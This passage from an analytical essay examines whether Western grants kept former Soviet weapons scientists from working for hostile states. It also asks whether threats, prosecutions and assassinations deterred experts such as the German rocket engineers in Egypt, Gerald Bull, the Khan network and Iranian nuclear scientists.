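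The need for tacit knowledge limits what a buyer gains from a sale, but scientists can still offer to sell, and tacit knowledge can be passed on. Danilenko had about six years to teach people who already had a laboratory and a budget, and they needed him for only one part of the problem. The students in St Petersburg could learn by doing. The Miass engineers would have had the best chance of transferring tacit knowledge, because a group that already knew how to work together would have taken much of it along. Their flight to Pyongyang was therefore probably more dangerous than the departure of any single expert.

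## Did paying weapons scientists to do other work make a difference?

Western governments and private donors paid tens of thousands of former Soviet scientists to do civilian research. The grants probably made some of them less willing to work for hostile states and kept others from giving up science. But they can't explain most of the scientists' restraint, because the main programmes reached almost nobody in the first years after the Soviet collapse, and much of the money later went to people who had never worked on weapons.

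### How the money reached a scientist

The US effort began in November 1991, when Congress passed an amendment by Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar. It allowed the Defense Department to spend up to $400 million helping to secure, transport and destroy Soviet weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction*. In February 1992, US Secretary of State James Baker and Russian President Boris Yeltsin also announced plans for a centre for the weapons scientists, according to Arms Control Wonk (2010).

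This became the ISTC, which the United States, the European Union, Japan and Russia founded in Moscow. A sister organisation in Kyiv, the Science and Technology Center in Ukraine, worked in much the same way. The Moscow centre began funding research in 1994 and the Ukrainian one in 1995.

GAO's *Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2001), a report by the audit agency of the US Congress, explains how a project got funding. A team of scientists wrote a proposal and sent it through their institute to their own government, which had to approve it and certify which members had senior weapons expertise. The centre then sent the proposal to the funding countries, which each decided whether to support it. In Washington, officials checked it against US policy, scientists judged its merit, and security agencies looked for military uses. US reviewers rejected a proposal for a rocket that could launch several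 satellites at once, because the same technology could launch several warheads.

US officials generally wanted senior weapons scientists to make up at least half of a team. Even good proposals often went unfunded because there wasn't enough money. Before a March 2001 meeting, US officials reviewed 148 proposals for the Moscow centre, found that 92 met their criteria and funded 31.

Scientists whose projects were funded received tax-free payments directly into their bank accounts. Senior weapons scientists earned $20 to $22 a day, when the average wage was about $4 a day in Russia and $2 in Ukraine. Someone who worked the maximum of 220 days would have made $4,400 to $4,840 in a year, slightly less than Iran reportedly offered some biologists for a month. Institutes could also receive up to 10 percent of a project's cost for overheads such as heating.

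The centre's staff visited each project at least once, interviewed scientists in confidence and compared their timesheets with the accounts. Pentagon auditors carried out another 84 audits in 1999 and 2000. In the worst violation the Ukrainian centre reported, a scientist charged for time he spent in hospital, and he paid the money back.

These checks protected reasonably well against fraud but did little to prevent weapons work. Institutes got 20 to 35 days' notice of a visit, and auditors had no right to ask what scientists did on days when the centre wasn't paying them. The agreements didn't even forbid the scientists from working on Russia's own nuclear weapons on those days.

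The US Energy Department ran two schemes of its own. Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention, which began in 1994, paired institutes with American laboratories and later companies, in the hope of creating lasting private jobs. The Nuclear Cities Initiative tried to bring civilian work to the closed nuclear cities and did not pay scientists directly. It ended in 2006, when its agreement with Russia expired.

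| Programme | Began | What it funded | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISTC, Moscow | 1994 | Civilian research | $283.2 million from all sources by March 2001 |
| Ukrainian centre, Kyiv | 1995 | Civilian research | $45.3 million from all sources by March 2001 |
| Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention | 1994 | Research with commercial potential | About $110 million by December 2000 |
| Nuclear Cities Initiative | 1998 | Civilian jobs in closed cities | About $16 million by December 2000 |

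By the spring of 2001 Congress had appropriated $227 million for the two centres, of which $133.9 million had gone to approved projects. The European Union had contributed $104.6 million and Japan $37.1 million. By the end of 2007 the ISTC had spent $785.2 million on 2,578 projects with 69,218 participants, according to Gerber and Ball's *Scientists in a Changed Institutional Environment* (2008). That is about $11,300 per participant, including equipment and overheads.

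### How many scientists, and when

Nobody knew how many people the programmes needed to reach. The centres' officials estimated that the Soviet Union had 30,000 to 75,000 senior weapons scientists when it collapsed. By the end of 2000, US-funded projects had employed about 9,700 of them, between an eighth and a third. Projects from all funders had employed about 21,000, which the State Department thought was about half of the total, though it had only anecdotal evidence for this.

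Most of the scientists worked on the projects part-time. In 2000, nearly half of the 6,544 senior scientists on US-funded projects worked 50 days or fewer. At $20 a day, 50 days of work paid $1,000, which the average Russian worker would have needed 250 days to earn. So even a small grant could greatly improve a family's finances, but it left the scientist free to do other work for most of the year.

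Timing is a bigger problem for the claim that the ISTC prevented a brain drain. State funding for Russian science fell by 75 percent between 1991 and 1994, but US-funded projects at the centres employed only 114 senior scientists in 1994, 333 in 1995 and 1,792 in 1996. Even if the other funders had employed three times as many as the US in 1995, the total would have been under 5 percent of the lowest estimate of the number of senior weapons scientists. The missile engineers from Miass tried to leave for North Korea two years before the ISTC funded its first project.

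The programmes may have influenced scientists even before paying them. The National Academies argued in an assessment of the ISTC that the chance of civilian work gave hope even to scientists who had no grant. This is plausible, because someone who expects a grant next year has a reason not to do anything irreversible this year, but nobody seems to have measured the effect.

### The survey of 602 scientists

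The best direct evidence that grants changed scientists' attitudes comes from a survey reported in *Russian Scientists and Rogue States* (2005), by Deborah Yarsike Ball, a national security analyst, and Theodore Gerber, a sociologist. They examined whether Western assistance made scientists less likely to help hostile governments. Between November 2002 and January 2003, a Russian polling firm interviewed 602 physicists, biologists and chemists at about 20 institutes. Half of the respondents had received Western grants, 12 percent had applied without success, and 38 percent had never applied.

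About 20 percent said they would consider working in North Korea, Iran, Syria or Iraq. The share was 12 percent among people who had received a Western grant and 25 percent among those who hadn't, according to the Wilson Center's *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*, an account of a talk Ball gave in December 2004. People with Western grants were also less willing than people who had only Russian ones. Russian grants did not reduce willingness at all, according to the summary of a 2005 conference paper with the same title, *Will Russian Scientists Go Rogue?*

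With about 300 people in each group, chance alone is unlikely to have produced a gap of 13 percentage points. A simple calculation gives a range of about 7 to 19 points for the true gap, but the uncertainty is somewhat larger because the respondents came from so few institutes. It is harder to tell whether the grants caused the gap.

Scientists drawn to the West may have been more likely to apply for Western money and less likely to consider Iran, whether or not they got a grant. Reviewers also favoured good scientists, who probably had better options. Unsuccessful applicants would be a useful comparison because they also wanted Western money, but the 25 percent figure combines them with people who never applied.

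The result for Russian grants is partial evidence against talent and ambition as the explanation for the gap. Scientists had to compete for those grants too, yet those who won them were no less willing to go. Western grants may have made a difference because they were usually larger and put scientists in touch with foreign colleagues who might later offer them work. But they may also have gone to people who already favored ties with the West.

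All the institutes in the survey had received some ISTC money. This makes the comparison between people with and without grants fairer, because many of them worked in the same places. It could also hide part of the programme's effect, if grants helped everyone at an institute by paying for equipment and overheads.

People's answers to the interviewers may not match what they would have done. Even counting only 30,000 senior weapons scientists, a fifth would be 6,000 people, while there are about a dozen known or suspected cases at most of anyone passing on weapons knowledge. A job in Iran also need not have involved weapons, and someone who would consider teaching physics in Tehran might refuse to work on a bomb.

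The interviewers also told people that the study was meant to evaluate Western aid. They promised confidentiality, but a scientist with a grant may have worried that admitting an interest in Iran would put the grant at risk. One without a grant may have exaggerated his interest to show that he needed help. Either response would make the grants look more effective than they were.

Some of the people most willing to leave had presumably already gone. The interviewers had to replace 130 scientists in their original sample who were working abroad or far away. Only 52 of those they reached refused to take part.

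The survey also missed the people who most worried Western governments. Russia's Ministry of Atomic Energy refused access to its institutes, so the sample came from open institutes that did both civilian and military research. A later round covered 600 people at eleven closed biological institutes, but those institutes insisted that their own employees conduct the interviews, and Gerber and Ball left the results out of their 2008 analysis.

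People in the open institutes who had done weapons work were as likely to consider moving as those who hadn't. Older scientists, who had the most Soviet experience, were less willing than younger ones. Both findings are mildly reassuring, though they may not apply to the bomb designers in the closed cities.

The study's origin is another reason for caution. Ball worked at Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory that also took part in the Energy Department's schemes. The State Department, which funded US participation in the ISTC, paid for the survey to evaluate the centre. Gerber and Ball say that State Department officials never pressed them to shape the results. Still, they concluded that the danger remained serious and that the programmes worked, which together make a case for continued funding.

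The findings may still be right. The interviewing seems to have been careful, and the polling firm called back 15 percent of respondents to confirm that their interviews had taken place. It is reasonable to believe that Western grants reduced willingness somewhat, but by less than the full 13 points.

There is little sign that the grants made a difference by strengthening scientists' consciences. Before their survey, Gerber and Ball held four discussion groups with physicists who had received ISTC money. All four groups were uncomfortable with the idea that scientists have a social responsibility, and two rejected any responsibility for how others use their work. One group compared a scientist to a prostitute who does whatever clients will pay for. The larger survey found a stronger sense of responsibility, but grants evidently went to many scientists who didn't feel it. For them, an alternative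 income may have mattered more than a moral objection.

### Scientists on either side of a line

A study of a different programme gives stronger evidence of cause and effect. In December 1992 the financier George Soros promised $100 million to support former Soviet science. His International Science Foundation soon gave more than 26,000 researchers $500 each, about a year's salary for a scientist at the time. These grants cost only about $13 million in total.

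Soros wanted to pay people quickly, so the foundation used simple criteria. Applicants needed at least three publications since 1988 in international or leading Soviet journals. They also had to have earned no more than $1,000 in 1992 and plan to spend most of 1993 on their research. The foundation paid every applicant who qualified within four months of announcing the scheme.

*Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli, 2011) used this rule to separate the effect of a grant from the qualities of the people who got one. A physicist with three published papers and another with two were probably similar in talent and in their wish to leave, because the difference could easily be due to luck or a slow editor. But the first could receive a year's salary and the second nothing. If people just above the cutoff did much better afterwards than people just below it, the grant is the likely reason. Economists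 call this method regression discontinuity.

Scientists who had published three papers may have been more productive in general than those who had published two, so Ganguli also compared how much each group's output changed over time. This removes differences that already existed and would have stayed constant. The announcement was sudden, so applicants had little chance to publish one more paper in order to qualify.

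The individual grants more than doubled publications among scientists near the eligibility cutoff. The grants also kept more of these scientists in science, especially outside Moscow, where salaries were lower and other work was scarcer. They seem to have reduced emigration too, but only in Moscow. *Saving Soviet Science* (Ganguli 2017), the published version, confirms the effects on publishing and staying in science and finds that they lasted.

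Soros's foundation gave another $1,000 to the best-scoring scientists to share with their research teams. These scientists published more as a result, but the money also seems to have made it easier for them to emigrate, probably because they stayed productive enough to attract foreign employers. A programme meant to prevent a brain drain can therefore cause one. Emigration to the United States need not be a security problem, but it is still a loss for the country the scientists leave.

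Ganguli's study does not measure weapons work or sales of knowledge. The grants went to basic researchers, and the results apply to those near the publication threshold, who may have reacted very differently from a senior bomb designer. Ganguli tracked the scientists through their publications and the addresses listed on them, so a physicist who stopped publishing to do secret weapons work could look the same in the data as one who had opened a shop.

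The results show that a small sum can keep people in a profession when its usual funding has collapsed. It is less clear that this reduces the danger. A grant makes a scientist less desperate, but he also keeps his skills and meets more foreigners, so he may be more useful to a buyer than a scientist who leaves to sell clothes and gradually loses touch with the field.

### Money for people without weapons experience

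A rough calculation suggests that the value of the grants depended heavily on who received them. Suppose the grants caused the entire gap in Ball and Gerber's survey, so that 13 in every 100 recipients stopped considering work in a hostile state. Among the 21,000 senior scientists the two centres had employed by 2001, that would be about 2,700 people. Suppose also, using the same invented odds as earlier, that only one in 400 willing people would have got an offer, accepted it and got past the security services. The grants would then have prevented about seven departures. The centres had spent $328.5 million on projects, or nearly $50 million for each departure prevented. That would be a very high price for stopping a technician, but a low one for stopping someone who could design a bomb.

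GAO's *Nuclear Nonproliferation* (2007) examined payment records from 97 projects under the Energy Department's Initiatives for Proliferation Prevention. Of the 6,453 people paid, 3,472 (54 percent) did not claim any experience with weapons of mass destruction, and they received about $10.1 million of the $25.1 million in payments. People who claimed weapons experience got about $5,000 each on average and the others about $2,900, so payments were only modestly weighted toward the intended group.

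At least 972 of those paid were born in 1970 or later, too young to have contributed much to Soviet weapons. The department's rules required 60 percent of each team to have relevant Soviet-era experience, but 58 of the 97 projects fell short. Its vetting could also miss changes of staff. The department reviewed the backgrounds of 18 people for a Ukrainian project to develop straw-fired boilers, but the project eventually paid 24 people, including only five of those 18.

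GAO chose the projects it examined by judgement and could use only those with complete records, so the share for the whole scheme may be higher or lower than 54 percent. It also relied on the scientists' own declarations of their backgrounds. Some had reason to exaggerate, since weapons experience helped a project win money, while others may have kept quiet about secret work. Russian authorities refused to provide résumés, and three officials from the American laboratories said it was illegal in Russia to ask participants about their backgrounds.

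The department said the scheme had created 2,790 lasting private-sector jobs, but it relied on companies and institutes to report them honestly. It credited one Russian institute with 350 jobs. Officials there told GAO that only 160 people had actually worked on the projects, mostly part-time.

Paying people without weapons experience was sometimes useful. A weapons chemist trying to develop a new drug, for example, might fail without colleagues who know about drugs. Officials at Livermore also argued that older experts could pass their knowledge on to younger scientists, so the younger ones were worth paying too. But that argument could justify paying almost anyone at a weapons institute.

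Officials at 10 of the 22 institutes GAO interviewed said the money helped them attract and keep young scientists who might otherwise have gone to the West. The programme was supposed to help people leave weapons work, but it may instead have helped weapons institutes survive. Some lawmakers were also alarmed that institutes receiving American money were sources of expertise for the nuclear power station Russia was building in Iran, according to the Arms Control Association's *GAO Report Chides Energy Department Program*.

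GAO had already found by 1999 that the scheme had paid people who were still working on Russian nuclear and chemical weapons, according to *Subsidizing Russia's nuclear scientists* (Waller, 1999), an opinion column hostile to the scheme. Congress then barred the Energy Department from using the scheme's money to pay people currently developing chemical or biological weapons, or people who had never worked on weapons of mass destruction. The 2007 audit suggests that the department struggled to exclude the second group.

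The Energy Department accepted most of GAO's recommendations in 2007, including one to keep better records of scientists' backgrounds. It rejected the call to reconsider whether the scheme was still needed, according to Government Executive's *GAO lashes U.S. effort to employ Russian weapons scientists* (2008). By then it had extended the scheme to Iraq and Libya. American laboratories spent 97 percent of the money for Libyan projects on management and oversight.

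### Whose interests the programmes served

That kind of spending fits Weiner's (2011) argument in *Our Own Worst Enemy?* that the US Defense, State and Energy departments each put their own institutional interests ahead of national security. Fedchenko (2012) writes in *Book Review* that once a department took charge of a programme, it tended to adapt the programme to its existing work.

Weiner writes in The Diplomat that officials took shortcuts because Russia wouldn't give them a list of its weapons experts. The Defense Department worked mostly with institutes that made conventional weapons, hoping they would set an example for the rest. One programme counted anyone with an advanced degree in biology as a potential bioweapons scientist. Weiner estimates that at least half of the programmes' resources went to people with no relevant weapons skills.

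Officials also had little idea who was likely to sell their expertise. The programmes worked only with people still employed at their institutes, so Vyacheslav Danilenko, who had left his institute before going to Iran, would not have been eligible. Laid-off experts had less money and supervision than colleagues who kept their jobs, so this rule probably excluded some of the people most likely to sell.

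Weiner thinks the programmes redirected far fewer people than intended, but that both countries gained from the contact and goodwill. This seems fair, because regular visits gave Western governments some idea of who worked at these institutes and how desperate they were, which they could not have learned from satellites.

Russian officials had reason to see the same visits differently. According to Fedchenko, they had worried since the ISTC's creation that foreign governments would influence Russia's security and scientific priorities. They also foresaw that institute directors would lose control of money paid directly to chosen scientists. Direct payment was a great advantage for unpaid scientists, but it made the ISTC unpopular with people who had influence in Moscow.

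Security agencies complained that the centre exposed Russia to military and commercial espionage, according to WMD Junction's *The Dying Voice of Cooperative Nonproliferation’s Greatest Advocates*. Other officials resented its tax-free status. As the economy recovered, the government also no longer wanted to look like a charity case, as China Daily's *Russia abandons $1B Western aid to weapons program* (2011) puts it.

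In August 2010 President Dmitry Medvedev signed a decree to withdraw Russia from the ISTC, without giving a reason. Russia sent the other members a formal note in July 2011 (Schweitzer 2012, *The life and legacy of Moscow’s science center*). The Moscow office stopped work in July 2015, and the headquarters moved to Astana, Kazakhstan (ISTC, *Withdrawal of the Russian Federation from the Agreement*).

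The centre's director, Adriaan van der Meer, told The Moscow Times (2011) that it would be "very silly" to destroy an investment of over $1 billion. He credited the centre with creating a civilian research community in Russia almost from scratch. That is an exaggeration, because the Soviet Academy of Sciences did a great deal of basic research long before the centre existed.

The National Academies made a more careful case for the ISTC in their assessment. They conceded that it couldn't stop determined espionage and that one or two sellers could do serious damage, but argued that it could still, at modest cost, reduce the incentive to sell. Ball and Gerber's survey gives some support to this narrower claim.

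But Russia also had a good argument that the programmes were no longer needed. By the time of the decree, most Soviet-era weapons scientists had died or retired, and the state was paying for science again. A senior Russian nuclear official had already told GAO that the Energy Department's scheme was no longer relevant. If poverty was the reason for the programmes, it made sense to end them when the scientists were no longer poor, though the loss of contact between Russian and Western laboratories was a real drawback.

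The Ukrainian centre lasted longer, but it too became a political target. In 2022 Russia's Defence Ministry accused it of distributing grants for Pentagon research on biological weapons. The centre and Western governments denied this. According to Euromaidan Press' *Trump cuts US from nuclear non-proliferation center* (2026), the Trump administration withdrew the United States from the centre in January 2026, along with many other international bodies it described as redundant, wasteful or hostile to American interests. The United States had provided 72 percent of the centre's project money up to 2000.

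## Do threats and punishment keep experts out of weapons programmes?

Threats and punishment have probably pushed some experts out of weapons programmes, but mainly those who had good work to go to. In the early 1960s Israel attacked German rocket engineers in Egypt while West Germany offered them jobs, and all the leading engineers had gone home by 1965. In other cases the punishment was too light or too uncertain to deter people, and sometimes it gave them another reason to stay.

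### German rocket engineers in Egypt

Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser, wanted missiles that could hit Israel, but his own engineers couldn't build them. In 1959 a group at a jet propulsion institute in Stuttgart offered to help because they felt underemployed in postwar Germany, according to *An atmosphere of near panic*, The Jerusalem Post's extract from a book by the Israeli journalist Ronen Bergman. The group's leaders, Eugen Sänger and Wolfgang Pilz, had both worked on rockets for Nazi Germany.

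Pilz said the team never included more than 20 Germans, over half of them young engineers and technicians. Bergman puts the number at about 35. Estimates of 500 or more include the people who built jet aircraft at Helwan, south of Cairo.

The first pressure on the group came from West Germany's transport minister, whose ministry helped fund the Stuttgart institute. The minister demanded that the institute dismiss everyone involved in the Egyptian work. Sänger gave up the work in 1961 and later became a professor in Berlin. *Agenten, Wissenschaftler und „Todesstrahlen“* (Riegler, 2014), which draws on Austrian, German and Swiss archives, recounts that the others moved to Cairo for good. The threat of dismissal worked on Sänger, the most eminent member of the group, but it removed his colleagues' best reason to go home.

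Israel began its attacks in 1962, after Egypt showed its rockets in public. The Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, first sent the engineers threatening letters.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1962 | Egypt parades its rockets through Cairo |
| September 1962 | Mossad agents kidnap Heinz Krug, who bought parts for the team in Munich, and later kill him |
| November 1962 | One bomb badly injures Pilz's secretary, and another kills five Egyptian workers |
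| February 1963 | A gunman shoots at Hans Kleinwächter, an electronics specialist, and fails to injure him |
| March 1963 | Swiss police arrest two men for threatening the daughter of Paul Goercke, another of the engineers. The head of the Mossad resigns |
| Spring 1964 | A wave of about 100 departures from Egypt begins |
| Mid-1965 | Pilz, the last senior rocket expert, has left |
| June 1967 | Egypt halts the rocket programme |

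The engineers did not flee at once. The Jewish news agency JTA reported in *German Scientists in Egypt Willing to Testify About Their Work* that 93 Germans signed letters defending their work after the arrests in Switzerland. Pilz, Goercke and Kleinwächter were reportedly among them. Riegler and the press reports of the time put most of the departures in 1964 and 1965, although some later accounts say the attacks had driven the scientists out by the end of 1963.

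### Fear, unpaid wages and better jobs

By the spring of 1964 the engineers had several new reasons to leave. Egypt was running out of foreign currency and had stopped paying some salaries. Hassan Kamil, the arms dealer who had recruited many of them, fell out with the Egyptian government and told the engineers to go home. West Germany had also expanded a rocket test site and joined a project to build a European satellite launcher, so it now offered the kind of work that Sänger's group had lacked in 1959.

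Governments may have arranged some of these jobs to draw the scientists out of Egypt. At a meeting in Bonn in March 1963, a senior official said that the constitution made it difficult to ban work in Egypt, and suggested finding the scientists other work instead. JTA's *Germany Reportedly Luring Scientists from Egypt with Higher Pay* carries unconfirmed reports that Bonn and other Western governments quietly did this. According to Riegler, good pay and conditions at home drew Goercke and six others out of the rocket programme.

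The aircraft workers are a rough comparison group, because most of the attacks were on people connected with the rockets. About 120 engineers and skilled workers, 60 percent of the staff at the factory that made aircraft fuselages, reportedly gave notice in late 1964. Fear of letter bombs is unlikely to have been the main reason for more than a few of them. But the rocket experts' leaders had all left by mid-1965, while about 250 foreign technicians were still working on aircraft in June 1967. The threats could explain that difference, but so could European demand for rocket engineers.

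The first wave of departures came more than a year after the last known attack, which suggests that wages and jobs mattered more than fear. But frightened people may have waited for their contracts to end. Pilz's contract, for example, ran until the summer of 1964. The threats may also have made a German job offer more attractive. Separating the two causes would require engineers who received only threats or only job offers, and most of the rocket team received both.

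Pilz's case shows how a threat can keep an expert in a weapons programme. In a television interview from Egypt, he said he wouldn't return in the foreseeable future because the German authorities had not guaranteed his safety, according to JTA's *German Rocket Expert Says Nasser Will Be Able to Orbit Satellites*. He had a reason to present himself as a victim, but his fear was reasonable, because the Mossad had kidnapped Krug in Munich and the gunman had attacked Kleinwächter in Germany.

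The violence did not scare off every newcomer either. JTA's *Number of German Rocket Experts Reported Increasing in Egypt* says that more than 120 Germans had arrived since early December 1964, more than had left when their contracts expired. Most were probably aircraft workers and less expert than Pilz, but Egypt could evidently still hire Germans two years after the bombings.

Historians disagree about how much the threats contributed to the programme's failure. A review of *Nasser and the Missile Age in the Middle East* (2007) reports that the book's author, the US defence intelligence analyst Owen Sirrs, credits both the scientists' return to Germany and Israeli coercion. Riegler puts more weight on Egypt's lack of precision industry. In *Stopping the Development of Weapons of Mass Destruction*, Oren (2022) discusses a recently declassified study that the Mossad wrote in 1982. Oren writes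 that the agency's own historians weren't sure the operation had been worth it, and that its part in the failure is "far from clear".

The missiles might well have failed even if everyone had stayed, because their guidance system had never worked properly. When Egypt took them out of storage in 1971, the one designed to fly 600 kilometres flew only 8, according to NTI, an American nonprofit that works to reduce nuclear dangers.

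### Gerald Bull

Gerald Bull, a Canadian engineer, wanted to build a gun big enough to fire satellites into orbit. The United States and Canada paid for his early experiments in the 1960s, then lost interest. Vermont Public's *When the Space Race and Arms Dealing Came to the Northeast Kingdom* (2022) covers the remote site on the Vermont-Quebec border where his company, the Space Research Corporation, worked.

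In the late 1970s the company sold South Africa advanced artillery technology and more than 50,000 shells, despite a United Nations arms embargo. Bull was convicted in the United States in 1980 and spent six months in prison. Smithsonian Magazine's *The Bizarre Story of Saddam Hussein’s Failed “Supergun”* says that he later distanced himself from the West, and that in 1988 Iraq gave him $25 million to start building his giant gun.

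The conviction had cost him his North American business, and he moved to Brussels. When The Wednesday Report, a Canadian defence newsletter, asked why he didn't try to sell to Canada, he answered that its government would buy nothing "with my name on it". He therefore had less to lose from a second offence than from the first.

Punishment can't be the whole explanation, since Bull was already selling to an embargoed government before anyone punished him. He also badly wanted to build the gun, and Iraq may have been the only customer willing to pay for it. The dates don't settle how much his conviction mattered. Smithsonian Magazine says Iraq first contacted him in 1981, soon after the conviction, while daviddarling.info, an online encyclopedia, describes an invitation to Baghdad in November 1987. The earlier date better fits the idea that his conviction sent him looking for new customers.

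His punishment didn't lead to close supervision either. In 1989 the United States approved computer exports to his company despite his conviction and concerns about his work for Iraq (Los Angeles Times, 1992). Information about the gun was already circulating among intelligence agencies that year, according to the newspaper's *U.S. Found to Have Eased Way for Iraqi Supergun*.

On 22 March 1990 an assassin killed Bull at the door of his Brussels apartment. Many people suspect Israel, but nobody has been convicted. Iraq never finished the full-sized gun, and United Nations inspectors destroyed a prototype after the 1991 Gulf War. The murder stopped Bull, but its effect on other engineers is less clear, because they couldn't be sure who had killed him or for which of his projects.

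### The Khan network

The engineers and traders in A. Q. Khan's smuggling network had little reason to fear the law. From the late 1980s until 2003 they helped supply Iran, Libya and North Korea. Several ran lawful engineering businesses in Europe or South Africa, so having a good alternative didn't keep them out of the network.

| Person | Country | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A. Q. Khan | Pakistan | Pardon in 2004, then house arrest until 2009 |
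| B. S. A. Tahir | Malaysia | Detention without trial, 2004–2008 |
| Henk Slebos | Netherlands | One year in prison, eight months of it suspended |
| Gerhard Wisser | South Africa | 18 years, all suspended |
| Daniel Geiges | South Africa | 13 years, all suspended |
| Gotthard Lerch | Germany | Five and a half years, including time already spent in custody |
| Urs and Marco Tinner | Switzerland | 50 and 41 months, which they had already served awaiting trial |

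The network was hard to prosecute. It spread its work over several countries, so each court saw only part of it, and many of the components had civilian uses. The Tinners had also helped the CIA, and the Swiss government destroyed many of the files in their case before the trial. Khan was a national hero in Pakistan, and a full trial might have exposed what officials there knew.

These penalties came only after the network had operated for more than fifteen years. Suppose a supplier expects to make $2 million and thinks he has a one in ten chance of ever being convicted and serving two years in prison. On average, he can expect about ten weeks in prison. Doubling either the sentence or the chance of conviction would raise that average to twenty weeks, but in practice the chance seems to matter more. The criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded in *Deterrence in the Twenty-First Century* (2013),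 a review of research on ordinary crime, that the certainty of being caught deters people much more than the severity of the punishment.

Several of the suppliers spent years under investigation and in custody, and others in the same trade may have noticed. But the men in the table learned what the penalties would be only after they had sold the technology.

### Iranian nuclear scientists

From January 2010 to January 2012, attackers in Tehran killed four scientists and engineers whom press reports linked to Iran's nuclear programme. A fifth, Fereydoon Abbasi, survived a car bomb. In November 2020, attackers used a remote-controlled machine gun to kill Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, who had led Iran's earlier research on nuclear weapons. Most analysts believe Israel was responsible, though it didn't officially say so at the time.

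In June 2025 Israel openly killed nuclear scientists, including Abbasi, during a twelve-day air war against Iran. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, told the Associated Press that at least 14 had died and that the loss would set the programme back by years. He also expected people to think twice before joining a future weapons programme.

Killing an expert removes his skills, which can delay a programme even if it deters no one. The killing is a deterrent only if other people leave or refuse to join.

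Independent analysts expected some delay but doubted it would last. Mark Fitzpatrick, a former US official who worked on nuclear proliferation, told the Associated Press that Iran had substitutes who were less qualified but would eventually finish the work. Pavel Podvig, who studies nuclear forces, thought the nuclear material mattered more than the people. Iran had spent decades training scientists and writing down what they learned, so it depended much less on a few experts than Nasser had.

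The earlier killings didn't visibly stop Iran from enriching uranium. The country had fewer than 9,000 centrifuges installed in early 2010 and about 19,000 by late 2013. But it might have installed them faster without the killings and the sabotage of the same period, and the number of centrifuges doesn't measure work on the bomb itself. The larger war of 2026 makes the effects of the 2025 killings even harder to isolate.

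The evidence on recruitment comes mostly from people with an interest in the answer. Israeli intelligence sources told Bergman that frightened scientists had asked to move to civilian projects, while Iranian media reported that students were asking to switch into nuclear subjects to honour the dead. Both could be true, since a senior scientist with children may react differently from an angry student. Nobody seems to have published an independent count of either group.

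The evidence about the government's resolve is better. Within days of Fakhrizadeh's death, Iran's parliament passed a law that required enrichment to a higher level and threatened to restrict international inspections. Lawmakers were already working on the bill, but the killing helped them pass it quickly. An attack meant to frighten scientists can therefore give their government political support for a bigger programme that will need more scientists.

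Iranian scientists also take a great risk by leaving. Shahram Amiri, a nuclear scientist, went to the United States in 2009, returned to Iran the next year and said the CIA had abducted him. American officials said he had come willingly. Iran hanged him as a spy in 2016. A colleague who feared being killed by an Israeli bomb would have to weigh that risk against the danger of appearing disloyal.

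The killings raise serious legal and moral objections. Agnès Callamard, then the United Nations expert on extrajudicial executions, said after Fakhrizadeh's death that targeted killing abroad, outside an armed conflict, violates the right to life. In wartime the law still protects civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities, and lawyers disagree about whether designing a weapon counts. Steven David, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University, considered the scientists legitimate targets because they were helping a government that had called for Israel's elimination. Laurie Blank, a law professor at Emory University, said outsiders knew too little about the scientists' work to judge.

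Assassination gives a person accused of weapons work no chance to answer the accusation. Bystanders die too, as the five Egyptian workers did in 1962 and some of the scientists' relatives did in 2025. Podvig also asked where such a policy would stop, and whether physics students would be next. Defenders reply that a nuclear weapon could kill far more people than the attacks do. That argument depends on whether the victims were building a weapon and whether killing them would prevent it, and both points were disputed.

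### What a threat needs in order to work

Deterrence can be added to the decision rule from earlier. Let *P* be the cost of the punishment to the expert, *q*₁ the chance of suffering it if he stays in the job, and *q*₀ the chance if he leaves. The threat lowers the value of the job, compared with leaving, by (*q*₁ − *q*₀)*P*. He therefore declines if

*v* + *m* + *dL* > *w* − (*q*₁ − *q*₀)*P*,

where *w* is the value of the job, *v* the value of his outside option, *m* his moral cost and *dL* the value he puts on his effect on the danger.

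Suppose an engineer with no moral doubts values a foreign weapons job at $50,000 a year more than his best job at home. He thinks there is a 2 percent chance each year that someone will attack him, and he values avoiding an attack at $5 million. If leaving would make him safe, escaping the threat is worth $100,000 a year to him, so he goes home. But if he thinks he would still face a 1.5 percent chance of attack each year at home, leaving reduces the danger by only half a percentage point, which is worth $25,000 a year to him, so he stays.

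A threat therefore works only if it comes with a believable promise to leave people alone once they stop. Pilz apparently didn't believe such a promise. More attacks on German soil might have frightened him further without making him any more willing to return.

| | Detection | Credibility | Somewhere else to go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal punishment | Investigators can find out what he sold or taught | Courts are likely to convict him, and the sentence outweighs the profit | He can earn a lawful living, even after a conviction |
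| Travel and employment controls | Officials know who has the skills and where he is going | They will enforce the rules, and other countries won't let him slip through | He can find decent work at home |
| Violence | The attackers know who works on the programme | They can reach him, and will stop if he leaves | His employer lets him go, and he is safe afterwards |

Controls on travel and jobs seem milder than the other two, but a democracy may find them hard to impose. West Germany's chancellor, Ludwig Erhard, said in 1964 that he had no legal means of stopping the work in Egypt. According to JTA's *Bonn Acts on Israel's Complaint Against German Experts in Egypt*, he also ordered a change to the passport rules to stop Germans doing such work in "troubled areas". JTA's *Aircraft Officials in Germany Confirm Sending More Experts to Egypt* (1965) reports that about 60 more aircraft technicians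 had still reached Egypt by January 1965, despite American efforts to prevent it.

Bonn also hesitated because it feared that a ban would lead Arab countries to recognise East Germany, and that Nasser would replace the West Germans with experts from the Soviet bloc. Controls in one country do little if a buyer can recruit in another, or if scientists can sell their knowledge without travelling, as some Russians could despite their country's secrecy laws.

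Violence can be used without courts or border guards, but it gives the expert the least reason to trust whoever is threatening him. It also gives his employer an excuse to guard him more closely, and guards who protect him from assassins can stop him from leaving. Egypt tried to stop some of the Germans from leaving even without that excuse.

Legal punishment has the advantage that a court can say exactly what is forbidden and when the punishment will end. It can still backfire by reducing *v*. Suppose the prospect of a second prison sentence makes an illegal contract worth $100,000 less to a convicted engineer, but his criminal record reduces his lawful earnings by $200,000. He is now more likely to take illegal work than before his conviction.

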